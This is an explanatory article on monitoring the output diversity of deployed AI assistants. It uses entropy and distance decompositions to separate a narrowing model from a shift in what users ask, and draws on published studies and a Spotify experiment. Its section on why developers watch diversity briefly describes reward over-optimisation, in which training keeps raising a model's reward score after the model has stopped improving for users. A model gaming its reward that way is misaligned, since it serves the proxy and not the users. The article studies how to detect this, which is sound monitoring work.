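# Output diversity in live AI traffic: telling a narrowing model from a change in what users ask

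## What output diversity measures in live traffic, and what can change it

Output diversity is the variety of the responses that an AI system produces. Researchers measure it in the laboratory by drawing many responses to one prompt and comparing them. A company that runs a public chatbot or similar tool can also measure it on live traffic, by calculating how varied the responses sent to users were over some period. Developers measure diversity because training that pushes a model too hard towards a reward often leaves it with only a few kinds of response. But the variety of responses also depends on what people ask for. If many users switch from asking for poems to tax advice, the mix of responses changes even though the system has stayed the same.

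### One figure a week

Suppose a company draws a random sample of its assistant's conversations each week. A classifier, usually another language model, labels each conversation's main output by type, such as a document or a piece of code. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude assistant, does something similar in the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. Its classifier uses more than 30 types and identified an output in 93% of conversations. The main output was an explanation in 17% of conversations, a document or report in 15%, and guidance in 11%.

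The company in the example then boils its list of shares down to one number, the entropy. Write Y for the output type and p(y) for the share of outputs that have type y. The entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and its unit is the bit. Take an assistant with four types of output, where documents make up a half, code a quarter, and explanations and advice an eighth each. The four terms of the sum are 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. If all four types were equally common it would be 2 bits, the most that four types allow. If documents took 97% and the other types 1% each, it would be about 0.24 bits.

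Entropy in bits is easier to picture when converted to an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. The effective number equals 2 to the power of the entropy. The three assistants above have effective numbers of about 3.4, exactly 4, and about 1.2.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it would still be 1.75 bits in a week when code and documents swapped shares. It also reflects only differences between the classifier's types. If "poem" is a single type, a thousand poems on different subjects give the same entropy as a thousand near-copies of one poem.

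### Why developers watch it

In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, a model generates responses, a reward scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a few styles of response score well nearly every time, each update shifts a little more probability to them from all other styles, including responses that users would have liked just as much. A reward that scores each response on its own gives no credit for variety. It also only approximates what users want, so a model's score can keep improving after the model has stopped getting better for users. This is called over-optimisation, and a shrinking range of responses is one sign of it that a developer can easily check.

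Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the shrinkage in Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They compared 13 versions from different stages of training, drawing 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the reinforcement learning stage of one line of models erased 37% of the diversity that the original base model had. Their explanation is that the reward for checkably correct answers "concentrates probability on the dominant correct strategy". Over all the tasks, the effective number of distinct responses fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished ones. (They computed that number from how similar the responses were in meaning, without sorting them into types.)

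Their results also show why a fall in diversity does not establish over-optimisation. The biggest single loss came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any reward was involved. In the line of models that reasons step by step, this stage removed 62% of base diversity on average, and reinforcement learning then restored about four points. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their base diversity.

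Some of the lost diversity was also welcome, because it consisted of wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the fall on a set of short programming exercises, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Story-writing is harder to judge. A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of different stories per prompt dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. The reasoning models' stories became much more varied in wording even as they grew closer in meaning, so a developer who counted distinct phrases would have seen diversity rise.

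Still, Karouzos and colleagues had a large advantage over anyone reading a weekly chart, because they gave every version of the model the same prompts. Any differences they found could not have come from the questions.

### Two causes behind the figure

The policy is the whole rule that turns an input into a distribution over outputs. It includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer sends with every request), the sampling settings, the documents that a search tool retrieves, and any router that decides which of several models will answer. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, makes responses more uniform. A new system prompt that asks for short answers in bullet points can do the same. Both are policy changes, even if the weights stay the same. *How People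 Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, notes that ChatGPT has run on several successive models since its launch and that OpenAI occasionally updates both the weights and the system prompt.

Many products let users pick the model from a menu, which makes it unclear whether the choice of model belongs to the input or the policy. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that paying users picked Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 55% of their computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of their educational ones. Because the user makes this choice, it seems most sensible to treat it as part of the input, and to treat an automatic router as part of the policy.

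The other cause is the input mix, the distribution of prompts in live traffic over a given period. Live prompts rarely repeat word for word, so a team will usually group similar ones into contexts, also known as strata: one task, say, or one language. Write w(c) for the share of traffic in context c, and π(y|c) for the probability that the policy gives an output of type y there. The share of type y in the pooled traffic is then

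p(y) = Σ w(c) π(y|c),

where the sum runs over the contexts. The weekly figure uses only the left-hand side. It measures marginal diversity, the variety of all outputs pooled together. Conditional diversity is the variety of outputs for a given input or context, averaged over a stated input mix; its symbol is H(Y|X) for single inputs and H(Y|C) for contexts. An exact identity, which the next section derives, links the two.

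A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose an assistant has two contexts, work and personal. In work conversations, half the outputs are documents, a quarter are code, an eighth are explanations and an eighth are advice. In personal conversations, half are explanations, a quarter are advice, an eighth are documents and an eighth are code. In the third week the policy narrows, so that work conversations produce only documents (three quarters) and code (one quarter), and personal conversations produce only explanations (three quarters) and advice (one quarter).

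| Week | Work / personal traffic | Policy | Marginal diversity | Effective number | Conditional diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | Original | 1.95 bits | 3.88 | 1.75 bits |
| 2 | 90% / 10% | Original | 1.83 bits | 3.55 | 1.75 bits |
| 3 | 50% / 50% | Narrowed | 1.81 bits | 3.51 | 0.81 bits |

From week 1 to week 2 the policy stays the same, and the pooled figure drops only because of a demand shift, a change in the input mix. From week 2 to week 3 the pooled figure hardly moves, but the variety within each kind of conversation falls by more than half. This is policy narrowing, a fall in diversity that remains when the input mix is held fixed. The return of personal traffic offsets this fall in the pooled figure. An engineer with only that figure would miss the narrowing in week 3, after wrongly suspecting a problem with the model in week 2.

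### How much input mixes move

What people ask for changes with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic found that the personal share of Claude conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and personal conversations produce different things from work ones. Documents and reports are the output of 20% of work conversations and 6% of personal ones, while explanations are the output of 9% of work conversations and 25% of personal ones. A sample from a Saturday will therefore differ from a Tuesday's even if the model hasn't changed. Measuring over whole weeks removes that problem but leaves seasonal differences. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

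The changes are larger over a few months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, according to Anthropic's March report. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations. Anthropic attributes this to winter holidays in some countries, an influx of more casual users, and coding work moving from the chat product to the developer interface. The February sample also coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. A difference in output diversity between those two months could therefore come from the change in what users asked, the change in model, or both.

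For ChatGPT there is a full year of figures. Chatterji and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic:

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |

On these rounded shares, with all other messages grouped into a sixth category, the effective number of topics rose from about 4.6 to about 5.1. A broadening mix of topics like this tends to raise marginal diversity, which could hide a narrowing model.

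The mix of requests would have shifted even within a fixed group of users. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute mainly to people changing what they used ChatGPT for, and less to new kinds of users joining. Some of the shift also came from changes to the product. Multimedia requests jumped in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image tools, and their share has since reached 7.8% worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Language matters too, as over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

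Topic shares describe prompts only coarsely. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, a 2026 paper for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Seegmiller and Preum compared the text itself. From WildChat, a public collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models, they built 192 pairs of prompt sets: 64 that differed in time, 56 in user group and 72 in region. They compared the sets in each pair using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text have a similar make-up and close to 0 when they have little in common. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. Pairs that differed in time averaged 0.54, those that differed in user group 0.61, and those that differed in region only 0.05. Language differences may account for part of the regional gap, because one of the study's examples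 from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English prompts.

In the same paper, Seegmiller and Preum measured performance, not output diversity. They trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts (1.56 million for each of three base models), then compared each one with a model trained on prompts like those in the test. Another language model judged which response was better. On average, the model with the mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons, a figure that should not be read as a fall in quality or variety. For shifts over time alone, the result was much closer, with 44% lost and 37% won. For monitoring diversity, the useful part of the study is its measurement of how far prompts shift.

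In the 30 pairs of prompts read for each kind of shift, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the format, while earlier ones were more casual and exploratory. Heavy users often reused the same template. The sample is small but suggestive. A prompt that specifies the format leaves the model fewer ways to answer, so two weeks with identical shares of writing, coding and advice can still differ in how much variety the prompts allow.

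## Splitting overall diversity into within-context and between-context parts

A week's pooled outputs can vary because the model responds to the same kind of request in many ways, and because it responds differently to different kinds of request. An identity from information theory splits overall diversity exactly into these two parts.

As an example, suppose an assistant's traffic falls into three contexts: code, factual questions and creative writing. Code requests lead to 2 types of output, factual questions to 4 and creative requests to 32. Within a context all types are equally likely, and no type appears in more than one context. The entropies of the three contexts are therefore 1, 2 and 5 bits. Initially, code and factual questions each make up 25% of traffic, and creative requests make up 50%.

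### The entropy identity

The identity is easiest to derive from the idea of surprise. The surprise of an output is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so an output with a probability of one eighth has a surprise of 3 bits. Entropy is average surprise. Someone who sees only the outputs has to judge each one by its share of all traffic, p(y). Someone who also sees the prompt x can use the probability that the policy gives that output for that prompt, π(y|x). Their average surprises are

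H(Y) = −Σ p(x) π(y|x) log₂ p(y)

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) π(y|x) log₂ π(y|x),

where p(x) is the prompt's share of traffic and both sums run over every pair of prompt and output. The first line is the ordinary entropy formula in a longer form, because adding up p(x) π(y|x) over all prompts gives p(y). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) π(y|x) log₂ [π(y|x) / p(y)].

The right-hand side is the definition of the mutual information I(X;Y), the average number of bits by which knowing the prompt reduces the surprise of the output. Moving one term across gives the identity:

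H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y).

This decomposition holds for any policy and any input mix, as long as all three terms use the same mix. Mutual information is never negative, so marginal entropy is at least as large as conditional entropy. The two are equal only if every prompt gets the same distribution of outputs. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it equals the average number of bits that an output reveals about which prompt it came from.

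The same steps work with contexts in place of prompts, and give H(Y) = H(Y|C) + I(C;Y). The last term is the between-context information. In the example, each type of code output makes up half of a quarter of all traffic, or one eighth, so its surprise is 3 bits for someone who doesn't know the context and 1 bit for someone who does. The other contexts work in the same way:

| Context | Share of traffic | Surprise, context unknown | Surprise, context known | Difference |
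|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25% | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Factual | 25% | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Creative | 50% | 6 bits | 5 bits | 1 bit |
| Weighted average | | H(Y) = 4.75 bits | H(Y\|C) = 3.25 bits | I(C;Y) = 1.5 bits |

Because the contexts share no types, each output determines its context, so I(C;Y) equals the entropy of the traffic shares, 1.5 bits. Since the bits add, the effective numbers multiply. About 9.5 types within a context times about 2.8 contexts gives about 26.9 types overall.

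### Variation between prompts inside a context

A context contains many different prompts, and part of the variety inside it comes from them. If each prompt belongs to exactly one context, the identity has three terms:

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|C) + I(C;Y).

The middle term is the variety that arises because different prompts in the same context get different outputs. H(Y|C) combines it with H(Y|X), the variety of responses to a single prompt. Suppose half of the creative requests ask for poems and half for stories, and each half leads to its own 16 types. Of the 5 bits in the creative context, 1 comes from what users asked for and 4 come from the policy. If all the poetry requests became story requests, the creative context would drop to 4 bits even though the policy hadn't changed. It would also drop to 4 bits if the requests stayed the same and the policy lost half of its creative types.

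This matters less when the prompts in a context differ only in wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argues that language models give very uniform answers to open-ended questions, tested paraphrases using 30 queries in five versions each, with 20 responses per prompt from each of 42 models. An embedding model turned each response into a vector representing its meaning, and the similarity of two responses was the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Average similarity was 0.821 among responses to the same prompt and 0.781 among responses to an original prompt and its paraphrases. Grouping paraphrases into one context therefore adds little extra variety to the within-context figure.

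Live logs usually contain one response per prompt, so H(Y|X) can't be measured directly. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither repeated responses nor hard boundaries between contexts. It builds on the Vendi score, which converts a table of similarities between outputs into an effective number of distinct outputs. The method adds a similarity table for the prompts and multiplies the two tables entry by entry, so that two samples count as alike only if both their prompts and their outputs are alike. The entropy of the combined table minus the entropy of the prompt table gives a conditional entropy. The ordinary Vendi score is exactly the product of a conditional score and an information score.

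Jalali and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sets of pictures of dogs and birds from the image generator DALL·E 3. The first set shows many breeds in response to similar prompts. The second shows the same dog and the same bird in many scenes, because the prompts asked for different scenes. The second set had higher ordinary diversity scores, but the first had higher conditional scores. Jalali and colleagues call the variety in the first set model-induced and the variety in the second prompt-induced. A developer worried that a model is narrowing cares mainly about the model-induced kind.

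### Why the conditional figure still depends on the mix

It is tempting to conclude that a developer should simply plot H(Y|C) every week instead of H(Y). But H(Y|C) is an average over contexts, and live traffic supplies the weights. Suppose that code requests grow from 25% to 50% of traffic and creative requests shrink from 50% to 25%, while the policy stays the same. Each context still has its old entropy of 1, 2 or 5 bits. The average, however, is now

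0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25 bits,

down from 3.25. Marginal entropy drops from 4.75 to 3.75 bits, and its effective number halves from 26.9 to 13.5. The between-context information stays at 1.5 bits because the traffic shares are the same three numbers in a different order. The entire fall therefore appears in the conditional term, and a developer who took that term as a measure of the policy would blame a model that hadn't changed.

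In the earlier example of work and personal conversations, a demand shift left conditional diversity at 1.75 bits only because both contexts had the same entropy. Real contexts differ in diversity. On one of Karouzos and colleagues' measures, responses to a single prompt had a diversity of 0.72 for news summaries and 1.02 for story-writing in the same finished model. A shift from stories to summaries would therefore lower the average even if the model did not change.

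The opposite error, in which a change in the request mix hides a narrowing policy, is at least as serious. Suppose the mix moves from 50% code and 25% creative requests back to 25% code and 50% creative. If the policy stayed the same, marginal entropy would return to 4.75 bits. But if the policy narrows in the meantime so that creative requests lead to only 8 types of output (3 bits), marginal entropy stays at exactly 3.75 bits and average conditional entropy stays at 2.25 bits. If the creative outputs shrink only to 16 types, both figures rise even though the policy has narrowed.

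| Code / factual / creative traffic | Creative types | H(Y\|C) | I(C;Y) | H(Y) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 50% | 32 | 3.25 bits | 1.5 bits | 4.75 bits | 26.9 |
| 50 / 25 / 25% | 32 | 2.25 bits | 1.5 bits | 3.75 bits | 13.5 |
| 25 / 25 / 50% | 16 | 2.75 bits | 1.5 bits | 4.25 bits | 19.0 |
| 25 / 25 / 50% | 8 | 2.25 bits | 1.5 bits | 3.75 bits | 13.5 |

The second and fourth rows match in every entropy column, although the fourth policy has lost three quarters of its creative output types. The identity still holds, but it splits diversity at one moment under one input mix, so a comparison between two moments also needs the mix to be the same in both. The loss shows up in the creative context's own entropy, which fell from 5 bits to 3. A developer who wants a single figure can average the context entropies with fixed weights, and can then also divide a change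 into a policy effect and a mix effect.

### The same split for average pairwise distance

Many teams turn each response into an embedding instead of sorting outputs into types. They then report the average distance between pairs of responses, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) derives a matching identity for this measure.

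If all the vectors have length 1, the average distance over all pairs (counting each response's zero distance to itself) equals the variance of the vectors around their mean. Variance splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between them. Write Q for the pooled average distance, Q(c) for the average distance within context c, μ(c) for the mean vector of that context and μ for the mean vector of all traffic. Then

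Q = Σ w(c) Q(c) + Σ w(c) ‖μ(c) − μ‖²,

where w(c) is again the context's share of traffic. The second sum measures how far the contexts' average responses lie from the overall average.

Schaeffer and colleagues grouped responses by model rather than by context. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, with 50 responses from each model on each topic. The average distance within a model was about 0.191 and the pooled distance about 0.341, so differences between models contributed the remaining 0.150, or 44%. Their groups were equal in size, so they needed no weights. The split is exact only if the mean vectors are not rescaled. For their charts, they rescaled each model's mean vector to length 1 to compare only the directions of the models' average responses. This changes the between-group figure to 0.184, and the two parts then add up to 0.375, which is more than the total. Some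 other popular measures of spread, such as the effective number of dimensions of a set of embeddings, don't split into parts that add up to the total.

In the three-context example, suppose two outputs have distance 0 if they are of the same type and 1 if they are of different types. The pooled distance is then the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ in type. When traffic moves from creative writing to code under an unchanged policy, the pooled distance falls from 0.945 to 0.857, and entropy falls too. But when traffic moves back and the number of creative types drops from 32 to 8, the pooled distance rises from 0.857 to 0.922, while entropy stays at 3.75 bits. Pairwise distance changes little when a context with many types loses some of them, because two random outputs from that context are still likely to differ. Going from 32 types to 8 lowers the average distance within the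 creative context only from 0.97 to 0.88.

Another difficulty with real embeddings is that most of the pooled distance comes from differences in subject. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of responses to unrelated prompts from the original study of uniform answers and found a median similarity of about 0.11, or a distance of about 0.89. Responses to the same prompt have a similarity of 0.821, or a distance of only about 0.18. In traffic with thousands of different prompts, nearly every pair of responses comes from different prompts, so the pooled distance will be close to 0.89.

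A rough calculation from these figures shows how insensitive pooled distance is to a loss of variety within prompts. Suppose a policy loses half of that variety, so that the average distance between two responses to the same prompt falls from 0.18 to 0.09, while its average response to each prompt keeps the same direction in the embedding space. The pooled distance would then fall only from about 0.89 to about 0.88. A small change in the range of subjects users bring up could easily outweigh that drop.

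A large between-prompt part is also weak evidence about the policy's variety. The original study compared responses to the same prompt with responses to different prompts, and treated the gap in similarity as a sign of uniformity. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any person or model that sticks to the question will produce such a gap. For a stricter comparison, they took same-prompt responses that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Sharing a prompt therefore accounts for much of the high similarity in the original study, though some excess remained. For a monitoring team, average distance within a prompt is a compressed scale, because even responses that express different ideas are only about 0.3 apart.

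### Cross-context convergence

The cases so far changed either the mix of contexts or the variety of outputs within a context. A policy can also make outputs for different contexts more alike while leaving the outputs within each context as varied as before. The between-context part, I(C;Y), then falls, while the within-context part, H(Y|C), does not.

Suppose the output types for the three-context assistant are forms of response, such as a numbered list with a closing summary. Under the original mix, the policy starts to answer code requests in 2 of the 4 forms it uses for factual questions, and all 4 of those forms now also occur among its 32 creative forms. The contexts still have 1, 2 and 5 bits of entropy, so the conditional average is still 3.25 bits, and checking each context separately would not reveal a problem. But the between-context information drops from 1.5 to about 0.88 bits,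 which lowers marginal entropy from 4.75 to about 4.13 bits.

I(C;Y) also depends on the input mix. If the contexts shared no types, and code requests grew to 80% of traffic while the other two contexts made up 10% each, I(C;Y) would be about 0.92 bits even with no convergence. Dividing I(C;Y) by the entropy of the traffic shares corrects for this when contexts share no types, but only partly when they share some.

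Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured diversity both within and across inputs in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They took 16 responses from each model to each of 500 inputs. Per-input diversity was the average diversity of these sets of 16, and across-input diversity was the diversity of a set of 500 responses, one from each input. They found that RLHF, reinforcement learning with a reward based on human preferences, substantially lowered per-input diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning. It also lowered across-input diversity on some measures, from which they infer that RLHF models tend to write more similar text regardless of the input.

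That inference is incomplete because across-input diversity estimates marginal diversity, which includes the per-input part. It can therefore fall just because responses to each input have become less varied, even if responses to different inputs are as distinct as before. For measures that split exactly, such as average pairwise distance, subtracting the per-input figure from the across-input figure would show whether responses to different inputs have also become more alike.

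Per-input and across-input diversity can also move in opposite directions. *ORPO* (2024) introduced a method of training models on human preferences and compared it with DPO, an established method for the same purpose, on two small models, Phi-2 and Llama-2. The ORPO versions of both models had lower per-input diversity, but the ORPO version of Phi-2 had higher across-input diversity, which is measured on the pooled outputs. Since the total was higher and the within-input part lower, the between-input part must have been larger. This fits the paper's interpretation that ORPO made responses more specific to the instruction.

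### Template collapse in RAGEN-2

The most detailed study of convergence is by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, which act over several steps, on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, maths problems and online shopping. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their subject was the reasoning that a model writes before each action. They call the reasoning Z and everything the model has in front of it at that point X, and apply the same identity, H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X). High and low values of the two terms give four regimes:

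| | High I(X;Z): reasoning depends on the input | Low I(X;Z): reasoning ignores the input |
|---|---|---|
| High H(Z\|X): varied for one input | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Low H(Z\|X): uniform for one input | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Wang and colleagues call cross-context convergence "template collapse". They argue that the entropy monitoring developers commonly do during training misses it, because it measures H(Z|X), which stays high. A fall in entropy isn't a clear warning either, since the model may have become confident while still adapting its reasoning to each problem.

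I(X;Z), the mutual information between prompts and reasoning, can be estimated by taking a batch of prompts with several reasoning samples each and computing the probability the model would assign to each sample after every prompt in the batch. Reasoning that depends on its input is much more probable after its own prompt than after the others, while templated reasoning is about equally probable after all of them. The simplest measure is the share of samples that are most probable after their true prompt, which would be 1.56% by chance with 64 prompts. Another measure is the average gap in log-probability per token between the true prompt and an even mixture of all prompts in the batch. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, but no second model or extra responses.

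In training runs without the proposed remedy, the information measure fell early, before the success rate did, while H(Z|X) stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, one of the information measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for entropy were weakly negative (−0.11 to −0.14).

A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and the choice of runs may have raised it, because some runs differed in how strongly Wang and colleagues applied the remedy they had designed to keep reasoning tied to its input. One of their own comparisons also goes against the pattern. On the box-pushing puzzles, a rival method that discarded middling attempts at each puzzle raised the success rate from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The measure seems more useful for deciding when to look more closely than for replacing performance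 tests.

The paper attributes the collapse to problems on which all of a model's attempts earn about the same reward. The reward then gives training little direction, and the update comes mostly from other terms in the training objective, which keep the model close to its starting point or keep its entropy up. Those terms act in the same way on every problem, so they reduce the differences between problems but not the variety within each one. The paper's remedy is to train only on prompts whose attempts earn clearly different rewards.

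All of this evidence comes from training on reasoning tasks that the researchers chose, not from live traffic. The measure would need adapting for a deployed assistant. A response about tax is more probable after a question about tax than after a request for a poem, so in a batch of ordinary prompts nearly every response would match its own prompt, even if the model gave them all the same form. The measure would have to use prompts on similar subjects, or compare the form of responses with their subject removed.

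### A field experiment at Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on Spotify in which the two parts moved in opposite directions. Over two weeks in 2019, it covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. In the terms used for AI assistants, each user is a context and the recommendation method is the policy.

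Personal recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Among users who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity, the entropy of a user's streams over 13 podcast categories, was 11.51% lower on average. Aggregate diversity still rose by 5.96%, as listeners became less like one another.

Holtz and colleagues based the 5.96% on how far each listener's mix of categories lay from the average mix. It is therefore a counterpart of the between-context part, not a change in pooled entropy, as the word "aggregate" might suggest. They also examined pooled streams, but by podcast instead of by category. Among the 1,000 most popular podcasts, the Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration that is 0 when all items have equal shares, fell from 0.692 to 0.642. An analyst with only the platform's totals would have seen listening spread more evenly across podcasts, but could not have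 seen that the typical listener's range of categories had narrowed.

In discussing earlier research, they give a small example of the opposite pattern. Four users each consume a different item: A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B equally. The entropy within each user rises from 0 to 1 bit, the pooled entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, and the information between users falls from 2 bits to 0. Cross-context convergence is complete, even though each user's consumption has become more varied.

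The experiment also shows how much average individual diversity depends on which users are included. Personal recommendations increased the number of users who streamed any podcast by 36.33%. A user who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, so when Holtz and colleagues averaged over everyone in the experiment, individual diversity rose by 21.16%. Among listeners alone, it fell by 11.51%, but Holtz and colleagues do not treat this as a causal effect because the recommendations influenced who became a listener. They separately estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either kind of recommendation, using age, gender and account age to predict who these people were likely to be. For them, entropy fell by about 0.10 bits. That estimate depends on those three characteristics capturing the relevant differences between users, but it supports the view that personal recommendations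 narrowed what individual listeners chose.

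## Estimating diversity from finite samples

The identities that split diversity into parts assume known probabilities, but a monitoring team has only a sample of conversations. Its diversity estimates depend on how it compares responses and how many it collects, and changing either can shift an estimate as much as a real change in the model.

### When two responses count as different

Suppose an assistant gives three answers to people who want weekend ideas, "Go for a walk in the park", "Why not take a stroll through the park?" and "Go for a swim in the lake". All three differ as exact text. Exact matching is of little use for measuring the diversity of longer responses, because they almost never repeat word for word.

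Lexical measures compare short sequences of words. Distinct-3 is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number, including repeats. Self-BLEU measures how much each response's word sequences overlap with those of the other responses. The two park answers share no three-word sequence, so their Distinct-3 score is 1, the highest possible. The walk and the swim share "Go for a" and score 0.9, although they are different ideas.

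Semantic measures reverse this ranking. An embedding model would place the two park answers close together and the swim further away. Semantic entropy groups responses into clusters of meaning, where two responses share a cluster if each implies the other, and applies the entropy formula to the clusters' shares. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic entropy as a way to detect wrong answers.

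A model can gain lexical diversity without semantic diversity by finding more ways to word one idea, or semantic diversity without lexical diversity by fitting more ideas into one fixed template. The two kinds of measure can therefore move in opposite directions after an update, as they did for stories written by the Olmo 3 reasoning models.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) used both kinds of measure in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, a study of ways to get more varied outputs from language models, and added two more. For structural diversity, they had a language model reduce each response to a short outline, then compared the outlines' embeddings. For judged diversity, they had a language model rate how different each pair of responses was, from 1 to 10. For a team worried about over-optimisation, a semantic measure seems the best main choice, with a lexical one beside it to catch stock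 phrases.

A team has to use the same measure for every period it compares. A new embedding model, a new judge or a revised list of output types can change the diversity estimate even if the assistant and its users have not changed. After any such change, the team should rescore the older conversations.

### One response per prompt

In a log of 10,000 different prompts with one response each, every response makes up 100% of the responses to its prompt, so the entropy formula gives zero for every prompt, whatever the policy.

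A team can avoid this problem by sending each prompt to the model several times, which measures H(Y|X) directly but takes extra computation. Pooling similar prompts into contexts needs no new responses, but it measures H(Y|C) instead.

A developer who can see the model's probabilities can also use them to estimate entropy. Entropy is average surprise, so the surprise of one sampled response, −log₂ π(y|x), is an unbiased estimate of the entropy for its prompt. This estimate is very noisy for a single prompt, but the noise averages out over thousands of prompts. Zhang and colleagues use this method and divide each response's surprise by its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The method measures the entropy of exact text, so a new wording counts as much as a new idea. The probabilities must also reflect the temperature and other sampling settings that users get.

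### Conditional-Vendi and Conditional-RKE

The conditional Vendi score of Jalali and colleagues relies on kernels, functions that score how alike two items are, with 1 for identical items. For n prompts with one response each, the full calculation is:

1. Score the similarity of every pair of prompts and put the scores in an n-by-n table. Make a second table for the responses.
2. Multiply the two tables entry by entry to get a combined table.
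3. Divide each table by n and calculate its eigenvalues, a set of n numbers that are never negative and here add up to 1. If the items form separate groups of identical members, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares.
4. Put each table's eigenvalues into the entropy formula, as if they were shares. Subtract the entropy of the prompt table from that of the combined table, and raise 2 to the power of the difference.

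In an example with four conversations, where every similarity is either 0 or 1, two users ask for a poem and get different poems, and two ask about a tax rule and get the same answer. The prompt table has eigenvalues of ½ and ½, so its entropy is 1 bit. The combined table has eigenvalues of ¼, ¼ and ½, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The difference is 0.5 bits, which is also the average of the entropies of the poems (1 bit) and the tax answers (0 bits). Conditional-Vendi is 2 to the power of 0.5, or about 1.41.

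The response table alone also has 1.5 bits of entropy, so its ordinary Vendi score is about 2.83. The information score is 2^(1.5 + 1 − 1.5) = 2. Multiplying the conditional score of 1.41 by the information score of 2 gives the ordinary Vendi score, up to rounding.

Conditional-RKE works the same way but uses a simpler entropy, the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The score can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because it equals the sum of the squared entries in the prompt table divided by the same sum for the combined table. In the example, the score is 8 / 6, or about 1.33.

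The simpler entropy also needs less data. Jalali and colleagues prove that the error of Conditional-RKE shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their error bound for Conditional-Vendi also grows with the product of the two embeddings' dimensions, which is about 262,000 for two 512-dimensional embeddings. On a set of captioned photographs, Conditional-Vendi had not settled at 25,000 pairs, the most they could feasibly compute. They therefore propose a truncated version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues (10,000 in their tests) and adds the same amount to each so that they again sum to 1. The truncated score and Conditional-RKE both settled before 15,000 pairs. Truncated scores are comparable only if they keep the same number of eigenvalues.

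The scores also depend on how quickly the kernel's similarity falls as prompts become less alike. If all prompts counted as completely different, the prompt table and the combined table would be identical, and the conditional score would be 1 for any policy. The conditional score would equal the ordinary Vendi score if all prompts counted as the same. The kernel therefore pools similar prompts, much as contexts do.

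Like H(Y|C), the scores average over whatever prompts users send. For prompts in well-separated groups, Jalali and colleagues show that the truncated entropy is close to the average of the groups' entropies, weighted by their shares of the prompts. Conditional-RKE is close to a harmonic mean of the groups' scores, weighted by the squares of their shares. When code and creative requests swap shares in the three-context assistant, Conditional-Vendi therefore halves, and Conditional-RKE falls further, from about 6.9 to 2.6.

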